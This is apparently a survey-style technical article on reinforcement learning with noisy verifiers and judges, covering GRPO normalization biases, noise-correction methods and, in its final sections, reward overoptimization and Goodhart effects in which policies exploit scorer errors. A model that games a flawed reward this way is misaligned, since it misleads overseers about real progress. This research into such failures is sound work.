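The two rows with J = 0.3 show that false positives did more harm than false negatives in this experiment, as the gap J/σ(p) predicts. At an accuracy of 12.8%, the checker with only false negatives accepts about 4% of responses, so σ(p) is 0.19 and the gap is 1.56. The checker with only false positives accepts about 74%, so σ(p) is 0.44 and the gap is 0.68. Learning should therefore start more than twice as fast with only false negatives. The gaps are equal at p = 0.5, and above that the order reverses. At p = 0.9, the gap is 0.68 with only false negatives and 1.76 with only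 false positives. Rad and colleagues link the difference in accuracy to the 1/t² and 1/t rates, but those rates would favour the checker with only false positives, which did worse. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so its gap is J and the kind of mistake makes no difference to the average update.

So on an easier task, false negatives should do more harm than false positives. Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, report this for grade-school mathematics problems, where their larger model, with 1.5 billion parameters, got well over half the answers right. But the evidence is weak, because they ran each setting once and the two error rates have almost symmetric effects in the equation they fitted to the larger model's results. The equation even implies that a checker that rejects half of all right answers trains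 a slightly better model than a perfect checker does.

They also tested whether more computation makes up for noise and concluded that it doesn't, since accuracy gaps remained as they raised the group size from 8 to 32. But in further runs, the larger model did better with 30% flips and 64 responses per prompt than with a perfect checker and 4 responses, so that conclusion needs some qualification. Each run made a single pass through the data, so these results apply to a fixed budget and don't show where training would eventually settle.

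### How a KL penalty lowers the endpoint

*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2026) proves that when the training objective includes a KL penalty, noisy rewards lead to a strictly lower final accuracy, however long training lasts. This seems to contradict "rate, not fate", but Rad and colleagues' main result does not include a KL penalty.

They assume that each update fully maximizes the average advantage minus the penalty. The solution is the closed form for the KL-regularized optimum, with the advantage in place of the reward. It multiplies the reference policy's odds of a right against a wrong response by exp(gap/β), where the gap is again J/σ(p). If the reference policy has accuracy p₀ on the prompt and the current one has accuracy p, the next accuracy is

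p′ = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p₀)/p₀) · exp(−J / (β · σ(p))))

Noise reduces J/σ(p) at every p, which lowers the whole curve and therefore the *fixed point*, the accuracy at which p′ = p.

With β = 1, p₀ = 0.5 and 20% flips each way, the gap at p = 0.5 is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and the next accuracy is 1/(1 + e^−1.2) ≈ 0.769. The checker then accepts 66.1% of responses, so σ(p) is 0.473, the gap is 1.268 and the accuracy rises to 0.780. The next two steps give 0.7815 and 0.7816, where the accuracy settles. With a perfect checker, the accuracy goes to 0.881, 0.956, 0.993 and then more than 0.9999. Near p = 1 the clean standard deviation goes to zero, so the advantage gap grows without limit and outweighs the penalty. GRPO implementations add a small constant to the divisor, which keeps the endpoint just below 1. With 20% false negatives, σ(p) can't fall below 0.4 near p = 1, so the gap never exceeds 1.5.

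Under GRPO, the endpoint therefore depends on the kind of mistake as well as on J. The table gives the fixed points for β = 1 and p₀ = 0.5 under GRPO and, for comparison, under Dr. GRPO, where the gap is always J.

| Checker | J | Endpoint, GRPO | Endpoint, Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.0 | nearly 1 | 0.73 |
| 20% flips each way | 0.6 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| 40% false negatives only | 0.6 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
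| 40% false positives only | 0.6 | nearly 1 | 0.65 |

For Dr. GRPO, the noise compresses the reward by the factor J but leaves the penalty unchanged, which has the same effect as raising the penalty weight from β to β/J.

However, a penalty weight of β = 1 is very large. With β = 0.1 and the same 20% flips, the exponent near p = 1 is 0.6/(0.1 × 0.4) = 15, and the GRPO endpoint is about 0.9999997, roughly three in ten million below the endpoint with a perfect checker. The flips lower Dr. GRPO's endpoint more, but only by about a quarter of a percentage point, from 0.99995 to 0.9975.

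Rad and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion when they add a KL penalty to their own equation. The equation then has a single stable accuracy between 0 and 1, which depends on J and, if J is positive, approaches 1 as β goes to zero. The two papers give different values for this accuracy because they model the penalty's effect differently, but in both, whether random noise lowers the endpoint at all depends on the penalty.

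Gupta and Joshi reconcile the papers along these lines, and add that El Mansouri and colleagues' experiments had a fixed budget and no *ratio clipping*, a rule that limits how far an update can move a response's probability. Those two factors probably mattered much more than the penalty. With β = 0.01, as in those experiments, the Dr. GRPO endpoint for p₀ = 0.5 would be within a hundredth of a percentage point of the clean one even at the highest noise level, where J = 0.1. Yet noise at that level lowered Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 65.7% to 35.0%, a loss the fixed point can't explain. Slow, erratic progress over ten passes through the data is a likelier cause. In separate runs of 50 updates, standard PPO clipping raised the uncorrected accuracy by 6 or 7 points at each of three lower noise levels.

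The recursion also assumes that the policy can adjust its accuracy on each prompt independently. A real model shares its parameters across prompts, and the experiments measured accuracy on problems the model hadn't trained on.

### Correcting rewards during training

If noise shrinks the reward by a factor of J, one remedy is to divide by J. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls this the *backward correction*. It applies the surrogate reward of Wang and colleagues to language models, so it requires both error rates and becomes erratic as J approaches zero.

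In GRPO, applying the correction to the rewards has no effect. The correction only subtracts a constant and divides by a positive number, and the subtraction and division in GRPO's group normalization cancel both. Cai and colleagues therefore apply the correction after the normalization.

Their second method, the *forward correction*, needs only the false-negative rate. It weights the gradient terms so that the average update points in the same direction as it would with clean rewards, without trying to restore the clean reward's size. One way is to give accepted responses a weight of ρ₋ and rejected ones a weight of −(1 − ρ₋). With ρ₋ = 0.3 and ρ₊ = 0.1, a right response averages 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0, and a wrong one averages 0.1 × 0.3 − 0.9 × 0.7 = −0.6, which is −J. The false-positive rate affects how strongly the update discourages wrong responses, but the trainer doesn't need to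 know it. Since nothing is divided by J, the weights stay moderate even for a poor checker. Cai and colleagues found that the forward version converged faster and stayed stable under heavier noise.

Gupta and Joshi estimate ρ₋ during training by having a small language model recheck some of the responses that a rule-based checker rejects, a share they put at about 10%. In a test where false negatives depended on format, the forward correction scored 31.2, against 20.4 without correction. With real checkers, the gains over the rule-based reward were 1.2 to 2.8 points. Uncorrected noise also hurt performance outside the training task, with Llama-3.2-3B's score on a set of science questions falling from 73.9 to 43.9.

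El Mansouri and colleagues instead avoid the cancellation by changing GRPO's divisor. They compute surrogate rewards from both error rates, subtract the group mean, and divide by an estimate of the true rewards' standard deviation. They get this estimate by subtracting the variance that the flips are expected to add from the variance of the group's surrogate rewards. In a small group, the result can be negative. With 30% flips each way and four of five responses accepted, for example, the surrogate variance is 1.25 and the expected noise variance is 1.31. The algorithm then substitutes a small positive floor, and the choice of floor determines the size of the update. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the surrogate reward alone makes its average gradient equal to the one from true rewards.

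They tested the method with artificially flipped rewards and with reward models whose scores they converted to accept-or-reject verdicts. One mathematics reward model had a false-positive rate of 2% and a false-negative rate of 39%. Llama-3.2-1B trained on its verdicts reached 52.5% without correction and 59.2% with it. This 6.7-point gain was the largest with a real reward model. On code, the reward model accepted 53% of wrong programs and rejected 23% of correct ones. Correction raised the score of one language model trained on these verdicts from 9.0% to 10.5% and that of the other from 8.55% to 8.68%.

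With Dr. GRPO, correction improved final accuracy in all 22 comparisons, which is unlikely to be due to chance, but the size of the gains is less certain because each setting was run only once. With GRPO, El Mansouri and colleagues also tried the surrogate reward with its ordinary standard deviation as the divisor, which by their argument gives the same advantages as no correction. One such pair of runs ended at 76.5% and 72.8%. They interpret the drop as evidence that the correction needs both parts, but if the two procedures are equivalent, chance alone can change a result by almost 4 points.

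It is also unclear why the Dr. GRPO correction works as well as it does. The experiments used one pair of error rates for all prompts. Subtracting the false-positive rate therefore has no effect, because it shifts every reward and the group mean equally, and the correction only multiplies every advantage by 1/J. AdamW, the optimizer in these runs, divides each step by a running measure of gradient size, which largely cancels that change. The main remaining effect is a weaker KL penalty relative to the reward, and the penalty was already small. Uncorrected runs with β multiplied by J would show how much of the gain comes from the weaker penalty. In one test, the corrected Llama model reached 71.0% on noisy rewards, while the same model trained on exact rewards reached 65.7%, so some of the benefit may not come from removing noise.

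### Misjudged and drifting error rates

When training uses Dr. GRPO and a single pair of error rates applies, misestimating those rates is fairly harmless. If the trainer's estimate of J is Ĵ, the average corrected gradient is J/Ĵ times the clean one. Estimating J as 0.5 when it is really 0.6 makes the gradient 20% too large, which matters about as much as a slightly wrong learning rate. An estimate with the wrong sign is dangerous, because every update then points the wrong way.

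That becomes a real possibility near J = 0. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that about 8.8/(δ²J²) labelled examples each of right and wrong responses are enough to estimate J within a relative error δ with 95% confidence. For a 10% error, that is about 2,400 of each at J = 0.6 and nearly 88,000 at J = 0.1. Their calibration set had 747 of each, which guarantees an error in J of no more than 0.11 at the same confidence. That is accurate enough for their mathematics reward models but does not guarantee the right sign at J = 0.1.

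The wrong responses in that set were correct answers with altered numbers. A model's own mistakes may be more convincing, so the false-positive rate in training could be higher than the measured one. The forward correction has a similar weakness, because the model that rechecks rejections also makes errors. Suppose a rule accepts 400 of 1,000 responses, all of them correct, and wrongly rejects 100 of the other 600, so the true false-negative rate is 20%. Gupta and Joshi give error rates of about 34% false positives and 16% false negatives for a language model on competition problems. A model with those rates would accept about 250 of the 600 rejected responses, which would raise the estimated false-negative rate to about 39%.

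A single pair of error rates can also be right on average but wrong for most prompts. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that rejected 49% of correct answers on the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% on the easiest. If it accepted 5% of wrong answers throughout, J would be 0.46 on the hard problems and 0.94 on the easy ones. After one global correction, the hard problems would still have about half the weight of the easy ones.

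The same checker's false-positive rate rose from 32% to 83% as the models writing the answers got stronger. If the rate rose as much while a policy improved during training, and the false-negative rate stayed at 10%, J would fall from 0.58 to 0.07. A correction based on the starting rates would then leave the gradient at about an eighth of its proper size. If the false-negative rate also rose above 17%, J would turn negative, and the same correction would keep strengthening wrong answers. These measurements were made outside reinforcement learning, so it isn't known how fast J changes in a real run.

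Both corrections also assume that the mistakes are random. *When Are Finite-Sample Certificates Non-Vacuous for Verifier-Guided RLVR?* (2026) tested a noise-correction method under several kinds of error. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 72.4% with symmetric random errors to 71.6% when errors depended on confidence and 71.3% when two checkers made correlated errors. In a harder case from Gupta and Joshi's survey, the answer keys contained the model's own typical mistakes, and the forward correction failed even with the true error rates.

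## How do group normalization and voting turn random error into bias?

Resampled noise leaves the average update unchanged as long as the trainer only adds scores, subtracts them or multiplies them by constants. A nonlinear function of an unbiased estimate is generally biased. Suppose a response deserves a 5, and a judge gives it a 3 or a 7 with equal probability. The average score is 5, but the average squared score is 29 rather than 25. For a smooth function f and small noise of variance σ², the average of f over the noisy scores differs from f at the average score by about f″ · σ²/2, where f″ is the second derivative of f. This difference recurs every time the judge scores the response, so it behaves like persistent error even though the noise is resampled.

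GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation is nonlinear. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that normalizing the average rewards does not in general give the average advantages. Majority votes, medians, thresholds and logarithms are nonlinear too.

### Smaller advantages, unevenly

In a large group, the true rewards have variance s² and the mean of m calls adds noise of variance σ²/m. GRPO therefore divides by √(s² + σ²/m) instead of s. With exact scores, a response one standard deviation above the group's mean would get an advantage of 1. With noisy scores, its average advantage is

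s / √(s² + σ²/m)

The table gives values for s² = σ². The last column uses groups of eight and a formula that *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) derives for Gaussian noise.

| Calls per response | Average advantage | Chance that the advantage is positive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 86% |
| 2 | 0.82 | 93% |
| 4 | 0.89 | 98% |

The division doesn't affect the last column, because dividing by a positive number can't change a sign. In a large group, it also shrinks all of a prompt's advantages by the same factor, so the average update still favours the right responses. *SocialRL* (2026) proves that for a single prompt, the remaining directional bias shrinks like 1/n as the group grows.

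Larger groups don't remove the bias between prompts. For example, a judge with σ = 1 might score each response once for two prompts, one whose responses differ widely (s = 2) and one whose responses are nearly equal (s = 0.2). GRPO scales both sets of advantages to a standard deviation of 1. True differences then contribute 0.89 and noise 0.45 for the first prompt, compared with 0.20 and 0.98 for the second. (The squares of the two parts add to 1.) Under Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the figures would be 2 and 1 for the first prompt and 0.2 and 1 for the second. Division doesn't change the signal-to-noise ratio within each prompt, but relative to the first prompt's signal, it raises the second prompt's noise from half the size to slightly larger.

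### Groups of nearly equal responses

In the extreme case, eight responses are equally good and their averaged scores are 7.1, 6.9, 7.0, 7.2, 6.8, 7.0, 7.1 and 6.9. The standard deviation is about 0.12, so GRPO gives the fourth response an advantage of +1.63 and the fifth −1.63. Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, would give them +0.2 and −0.2. Averaging more calls per response doesn't help GRPO here. A hundred times as many calls would make the differences about ten times smaller, but the division would scale them back up. The advantages would shrink only once the differences were so small that the tiny constant in GRPO's divisor mattered.

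These advantages average to zero if the noise has the same distribution for every response, so the prompt adds only variance. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) calculates that even coin-flip rewards produce a mean squared advantage of 0.992 in groups of eight, where 1 is full size. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the error of a prompt's normalized gradient, and this bound is inversely proportional to the variance of the prompt's rewards.

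Rewards of 0 and 1 limit the problem, because any two of them are either equal or differ by 1. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that with such rewards the size of a group's GRPO update is proportional to the standard deviation of its rewards. Under Dr. GRPO it is proportional to the variance. In a group of eight that contains both rewards, the standard deviation lies between 0.33 and 0.5, so dividing by it changes the relative weight of two prompts by a factor of at most 1.51.

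Averaging votes removes that limit. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) trains models to recommend items, and the reward is the share of responders who named the item. If one list in a group of eight contains an item named by one of 40 responders, and the other lists score zero, that list's advantage is 2.65, the same as if all 40 had named the item. One training run with such rewards diverged, but another model trained normally once the trainers also controlled length, so this is a worst case. Averaging several accept-or-reject verdicts from a judge has the same side effect because it replaces 0 and 1 with fractions.

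El Mansouri and colleagues credit the division with making training more stable, because it keeps high-variance prompts from contributing outsized advantages. This is useful if the spread of scores is a poor guide to how much the model can learn from a prompt, but it does harm if a small spread means that the scores are mostly noise.

### Training without the division

In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 user prompts, with a reward model's scores as rewards and groups of eight. They measured the model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a judge compares responses with a reference model's. Dropping the division raised this win rate from 48.7% to 52.6%. On creative-writing prompts from another benchmark, the win rate rose from 61.1% to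 68.1%. They repeated the comparison with two rewards that also favoured variety, and the AlpacaEval win rate rose by 3.5 and 5.3 points. With one of these rewards, the creative-writing win rate fell by 0.9 points, well within its margin of error.

Li and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics with an exact checker. Average accuracy on four competition benchmarks was 23.4% with the division and 23.5% without it. They conclude that the division is harmful when rewards are noisy and tightly clustered, and makes little difference when rewards are exact.

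The results fit that account, but there is another possible explanation. The mathematics rewards were binary as well as exact, and binary rewards limit the effect of division whether or not they are exact. A test with exact but finely graded rewards would separate the two explanations. The reward model's errors in the first experiment were also persistent. The experiment shows that magnifying small score differences can hurt, whatever causes them. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) makes the same point with two groups of rewards, {0, 0.5, 1} and {0.45, 0.5, 0.55}, which get identical advantages after division. In its diagnostic run, training without the division improved faster and reached a higher peak.

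### Overconfident forecasts

Forecasting gives cleaner evidence that division can turn randomness into a wrong policy. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to state the probability of an event and rewarded them with the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. On average, this reward is highest when the model states the true probability.

Suppose the true probability is 70%, half of a group says 60% and the other half says 80%. If the event happens, the 80% forecast earns 0.29 more than the 60% forecast, and if it doesn't, it earns 0.69 less. The average difference is 0.7 × 0.29 − 0.3 × 0.69 ≈ −0.007, so the 60% forecast is slightly better. Group normalization, however, always gives the better half +1 and the worse half −1, whatever the size of the gap. The 80% forecast then earns 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.8 more on average. The same arithmetic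 applies to any such pair of forecasts, so for any event with a probability above 50%, training keeps pushing the forecast up.

In a simulation with 20 kinds of event, training with GRPO led to the most extreme forecasts available, 1% and 99%. The average gap between forecast and observed frequency was 0.239, compared with 0.002 when rewards were not divided by their group's standard deviation. When Bereket and Leskovec trained Qwen3-4B to predict the results of gene-editing experiments, the gap was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. Accuracy was almost the same, at 67% and 68%.

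Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, extend the analysis to events with several outcomes. In a large group, division makes the update aim at probabilities proportional to

q(k) / (σₖ + ε)

where q(k) is the true probability of outcome k, σₖ is the spread of the group's rewards if k happens, and ε is GRPO's small constant. With true probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and spreads of 1, 2 and 2, the update aims at about 0.67, 0.20 and 0.13. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 106 billion parameters, to forecast real events. Division made its probabilities worse under two different scoring rules, without a significant change in how often its top choice was right.

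Larger groups don't remove this bias, because all the responses in a group share one random outcome. A judge's noise is usually independent across responses, but it could be shared if the judge scored a whole group in one call or generated a new rubric for each group.

### Responses with noisier scores

When noise is independent, division can still favour one response over another if some scores are noisier than others. Let d be the difference between one response's score and the mean of the other n − 1 scores, and v the variance of those others. The GRPO advantage works out to

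A = √(n − 1) · d / √(n · v + d²)

This is an S-shaped function of d that never exceeds √(n − 1), or 2.65 for a group of eight. An unusual score increases the divisor, which partly offsets the score's effect.

For n = 8 and v = 1, a response that always scores 2 points above the others gets an advantage of 1.53. One that scores 0 or 4 points above them with equal probability has the same mean score, but its average advantage is only 1.08. For responses below the mean, noise instead reduces the penalty. The update therefore favours steady scores among good responses and noisy scores among bad ones.

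Skewed noise can also give a response an advantage it doesn't deserve. Suppose a response usually scores 1 point above the others, but one time in five the judge detects a serious flaw and scores it 4 points below them. Its mean score equals theirs, so its average advantage under Dr. GRPO would be zero. Under GRPO its average advantage is +0.27, because the formula shrinks the rare low score more than the common high one. In a group of 64, this advantage falls to about 0.08.

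### Votes, medians, thresholds and logarithms

A trainer who calls a judge several times also has to choose how to combine the scores. Suppose a judge gives response P a 9 with probability 0.4, a 5 with probability 0.35 and a 3 with probability 0.25, and always gives response Q a 6. The table shows the result of each rule when the judge is called very many times.

| Rule | P | Q | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
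| Mean score | 6.1 | 6 | P |
| Most common score | 9 | 6 | P |
| Median score | 5 | 6 | Q |
| Share of scores of 6 or more | 0.40 | 1 | Q |
| Share of scores of 7 or more | 0.40 | 0 | P |
| Mean logarithm of the score | 1.72 | 1.79 | Q |

Noise raises a response's average reward when the threshold is just above its expected score, since only a lucky score can pass, and lowers it when the threshold is just below. Noise lowers the average logarithm of a score, because the logarithm curve bends downwards, and raises the average square or exponential, because those curves bend upwards. Averaging scores before the nonlinear step reduces the bias. If the trainer averages four of P's scores and then takes the logarithm, the bias is about a quarter as large, whereas averaging four logarithms leaves it unchanged.

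Adding judge calls makes a majority vote steadier but more biased relative to the mean verdict. If a judge accepts a response 70% of the time, the majority of three calls accepts it 78% of the time and the majority of fifteen about 95%, while the mean verdict stays at 0.7.

Whether this is a fault depends on the intended reward. If responses are simply right or wrong, and a judge assesses each one correctly 80% of the time, a vote of three raises Youden's J from 0.6 to 0.79. But if the judge accepts some kind of wrong answer 60% of the time, more votes make that acceptance nearly certain, which turns resampled noise into persistent error. If 0.7 was a fair grade for a partly correct response, the vote erases the partial credit.

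### Normalizing each threshold separately

Patel, Wang and Dhillon (2026), in *ODRPO*, propose a different normalization for judges that give whole-number scores. The method, Ordinal Decomposition for Robust Policy Optimization, has three steps:

1. Replace a score r from 1 to 10 with ten indicators, where the kth is 1 if r ≥ k and 0 otherwise. A score of 7 becomes seven ones and three zeros.
2. For each k, subtract the group's mean indicator and divide by that indicator's standard deviation. A threshold that all or none of the responses reach contributes nothing.
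3. Add up the results for each response, optionally with a weight for each threshold.

Suppose eight responses score 8, 8, 7, 7, 7, 7, 6 and 1, and the 1 is a judging error.

| Score | GRPO advantage | ODRPO sum, unweighted |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.77 | 4.20 |
| 7 | 0.30 | 1.89 |
| 6 | −0.18 | −0.42 |
| 1 | −2.54 | −15.54 |

Under GRPO, the erroneous score shrinks the differences between all the other responses. If it had been a 6, the gap between an 8 and a 7 would have been 1.41 instead of 0.47. Under ODRPO that gap is 2.31 either way, because it depends only on how many responses reach 8. Both methods still heavily penalize the response that received the erroneous score. The gap between 7 and 1 is 6 times the gap between 8 and 7 under GRPO, and 7.5 times under unweighted ODRPO. One of the paper's weighting schemes, which favours high thresholds and those that about half the group reaches,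 reduces the ratio to 3.8.

Patel and colleagues trained two models with a judge that scored each response once. With their best weighting scheme, the average over three benchmarks rose from 46.9% under GRPO to 48.1% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 44.2% to 44.9% for Qwen3-4B. The largest relative gain, 14.8%, was on a test of factual grounding, where Qwen2.5-7B scored 16.3%, compared with 14.2% under MaxRL, which divides by the group's mean instead of its standard deviation. Unweighted ODRPO averaged 47.8% on Qwen2.5-7B, so most of that model's average gain over GRPO came from the decomposition.

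These gains are modest. ODRPO beat GRPO by 1.2 points on AlpacaEval, where a win rate over 805 prompts has a standard error of about 1.7 points. Reward also collapsed partway through the GRPO run but not the ODRPO run. Since the only baselines were GRPO and MaxRL, the experiments don't show whether ODRPO beats dropping the division.

### Does GRPO follow an objective?

Patel and colleagues also argue that with three or more reward levels, GRPO's average update is not the gradient of any single objective. Their example has groups of two and scores of 1, 2 and 3, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃. Normalization always gives the higher score +1 and the lower −1, so the average advantages are −(p₂ + p₃), p₁ − p₃ and p₁ + p₂. Since p₃ = 1 − p₁ − p₂, an objective with this gradient would need slopes of −1 − p₂ along p₁ and p₁ − 1 along p₂. The derivative of the first slope with respect to p₂ is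 −1, and that of the second with respect to p₁ is +1. These derivatives would have to be equal for such an objective to exist, so there isn't one.

With a noisy judge, this can produce circular preferences. Suppose one style of answer scores 2, 4 or 9 with equal probability, a second scores 1, 6 or 8, and a third 3, 5 or 7. All three average 5, but the first outscores the second, the second outscores the third, and the third outscores the first, each with probability 5/9. With groups of two, GRPO would push a policy from one style to the next and back again.

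The claim is correct, but it matters less in large groups, where the average update for a prompt is the gradient of its average score, divided by a positive number. No objective has exactly that gradient, but each small step still raises the prompt's average score, so the policy can't cycle on that prompt. Dr. GRPO does have an objective at any group size, the average score.

For large groups, ODRPO's objective is instead the sum over thresholds of (2/π) · arcsin(√P), where P is the probability that a response's score reaches the threshold. This objective gives the same value to a policy that always scores 4 and to one that scores 10 a quarter of the time and 1 otherwise, although the second averages only 3.25. A noisy judge can create such a spread by itself, so ODRPO doesn't remove the bias from noise. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that the method isn't guaranteed to optimize an objective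 under their best weighting scheme or with the batch normalization they used in their experiments.

### When added noise seems to help

Wei, Yu and colleagues (2025) report in *ReDit* that adding zero-mean noise, typically between −0.05 and +0.05, to each discrete reward speeds up learning. With the noise, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 52.6% on competition mathematics, against 48.0% with plain GRPO. It scored higher after 1,000 steps than plain GRPO did after 9,000. Qwen models can improve even with random rewards, so Wei and colleagues also tested Llama and Mistral models, which also improved.

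Noise this small hardly affects a mixed group. If one response in eight is correct, the standard deviation is 0.33 without the noise, and the noise shrinks the average advantages by less than 1%. It mainly affects groups in which every response has the same reward. Plain GRPO learns nothing from such a group, but with the noise, dividing by the group's tiny standard deviation produces full-size advantages in random directions. These average to zero, so they carry no information about which response is better, though they may help the policy get unstuck.

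Wei and colleagues explain the speed-up with a theorem that training is slow when rewards vary little across responses, and they add the noise variance to the reward variance in its bound. But fresh noise leaves each response's average reward unchanged, so it gives the policy no new differences to learn from. The bound is also a minimum on training time, and lowering a minimum doesn't show that training gets faster. Random updates on tied groups can't be the whole explanation either, because accuracy on grade-school problems also rose from 86.1% to 87.7% under Dr. GRPO, which doesn't magnify small noise. However, chance could account for much of that small gain.

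The benefit does not seem to carry over to rewards that are already noisy. When Wei and colleagues added the same noise to a reward model's continuous scores, learning speed and final accuracy did not change noticeably. A judge's own noise also breaks ties, but relative to the differences between responses, it is usually much larger than the noise ReDit adds. In ReDit's tests, noise between −0.5 and +0.5 gave worse results than noise a tenth of that size.

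## What happens when the error is a fixed property of the response?

Persistent error makes training favour responses that the scorer overrates, as well as good ones. If the error is unrelated to true quality and rarely extreme, the policy still improves, but part of its departure from the reference policy brings no benefit. If the scorer overrates a behaviour that tends to come with wrong answers, training can destroy an ability the model already had, and the scorer's average error rates are a poor predictor of this.

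### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006), a paper on decision analysis, shows that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed. This holds even if every estimate is unbiased, because an option is more likely to be chosen when its error is positive. If three options are equally good and their estimates have a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is on average 0.85 too high. If the true values are one standard deviation apart, the chosen option's estimate is still 0.54 too high on average, according to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction, even though the best option is chosen 73% of the time.

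Their remedy is to pull each estimate towards the value expected beforehand, pulling harder on less reliable ones. If all the estimates are equally unreliable, this makes expectations realistic but doesn't change the ranking, so it doesn't improve the choice.

In reinforcement learning, the same effect is called *maximization bias*. Van Hasselt (2010), in *Double Q-learning*, demonstrated it with simulated roulette, where the player can place any of 170 bets or walk away. Nearly every bet loses about 5 cents per dollar on average, but after 100,000 rounds of updates, Q-learning valued every bet at more than $20. Q-learning updates the value of an action using the highest estimated value at the next step. *Double Q-learning for Value-based* (2025) explains that this creates a feedback loop in which overestimates spread to other estimates. Van Hasselt's remedy is to keep two sets of estimates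 from separate data, using one to pick the action and the other to value it.

GRPO doesn't use its own value estimates this way, so it lacks that loop. But when the error is persistent, GRPO reinforces the same overrated responses at every update, and the effect accumulates.

### Gaussian errors under a KL penalty

Suppose that across the reference policy's responses to a prompt, the true reward is Gaussian with variance s² and the persistent error is an independent Gaussian with variance τ². The KL-regularized optimum multiplies each response's probability by exp(computed reward/β) and rescales. For a Gaussian reward with variance v, this raises the mean by v/β and costs a divergence of v/(2β²). The computed reward has variance s² + τ², so

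computed gain = (s² + τ²)/β, true gain = s²/β, divergence D = (s² + τ²)/(2β²)

Eliminating β gives the true gain at a fixed divergence:

s · √(2D) · √(s² / (s² + τ²))

The table shows the case s = 1, with τ = 1 wherever there is persistent error.

| Error | β | Divergence | True gain | Computed gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampled noise only | 0.5 | 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Persistent, same divergence | 0.71 | 2 | 1.41 | 2.83 |
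| Persistent, same β | 0.5 | 4 | 2.00 | 4.00 |

The true gain of 2.00 in the first row is the most that any policy could achieve at that divergence. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove that the gain is at most D/t + ts²/2 for every positive t, whatever information the policy learned from. Choosing t to minimize this bound gives s√(2D).

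In the third row, persistent error leaves the true gain unchanged and doubles the divergence. The persistent error d contributes a factor of exp(d/β) to each probability, and if d is independent of the true reward, this factor does not change the distribution of the true reward. The policy moves further from the reference policy, but the extra movement increases only the error part of the computed reward. This argument also holds for non-Gaussian distributions, as long as the average of exp(d/β) is finite.

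The loss of true reward therefore depends on how the trainer sets the penalty. In this model, a trainer who fixes β loses none. One who stops at a set divergence, or adjusts β to hold the divergence near a target, loses 29% of the gain. In both cases the computed gain is twice the true gain, so the training curve overstates how much the policy has improved.

### Heavy-tailed errors

The average of exp(d/β) is infinite for every β if the error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty then gives no protection. For any target computed reward and any KL divergence above zero, however small, some policy exceeds the target and stays within that divergence. If the true reward is light-tailed, such a policy's true reward is almost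 the same as the reference policy's.

The proof moves a small amount of probability far into the tail of the error distribution. Suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t³ under the reference policy. One policy could raise the chance of an error above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1%, and otherwise behave like the reference policy. Its average computed reward would rise by about 15, and its divergence from the reference policy would be about 0.15. Another policy could raise the chance of an error above a million to one in 100,000. Its average computed reward would also rise by about 15, but its divergence would be only 0.0003. In general, raising the chance of an error above t to c/t adds at least about c to the average computed reward and about −(c/t) · ln Pr(error > t) to the divergence. As t grows, the added divergence goes to zero if the tail is heavy, but grows roughly in proportion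 to t if the tail is Gaussian.

The theorem shows that these policies exist, but training may never find them. A run that samples a few million responses is unlikely to include a response with a probability of one in a billion. Kwa and colleagues also point out that the problem can't occur when the reward is bounded, as it is for checkers that return 0 or 1 and judges that score from 1 to 10.

Reward models have no such limit, so they tested two, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores of sampled text looked roughly Gaussian, apart from one ambiguous case with random tokens. They also searched for high-scoring token sequences against the larger model. A policy that produced the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would gain about 0.02 in reward at a divergence of 13.35. This small gain suggests light tails, although a stronger search might have found higher scores.

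### Measurements against a gold reward model

Independent, light-tailed error can't explain what Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), the first systematic measurements of this effect. They treated a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward, used it to label comparisons, and trained smaller reward models on the labels. They then optimized a policy against the smaller models. The gold score first rose and then fell, while the score used in training kept rising. With x for the square root of the KL divergence and fitted constants a and b, the gold score followed

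x · (a − b · log x) under reinforcement learning, and x · (a − b · x) under best-of-n

where best-of-n means sampling n responses and keeping the one with the highest score. They fitted the second formula on data up to n = 1,000, and it still predicted the results at n = 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher gold scores. A KL penalty acted like stopping early, since the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, though Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their settings.

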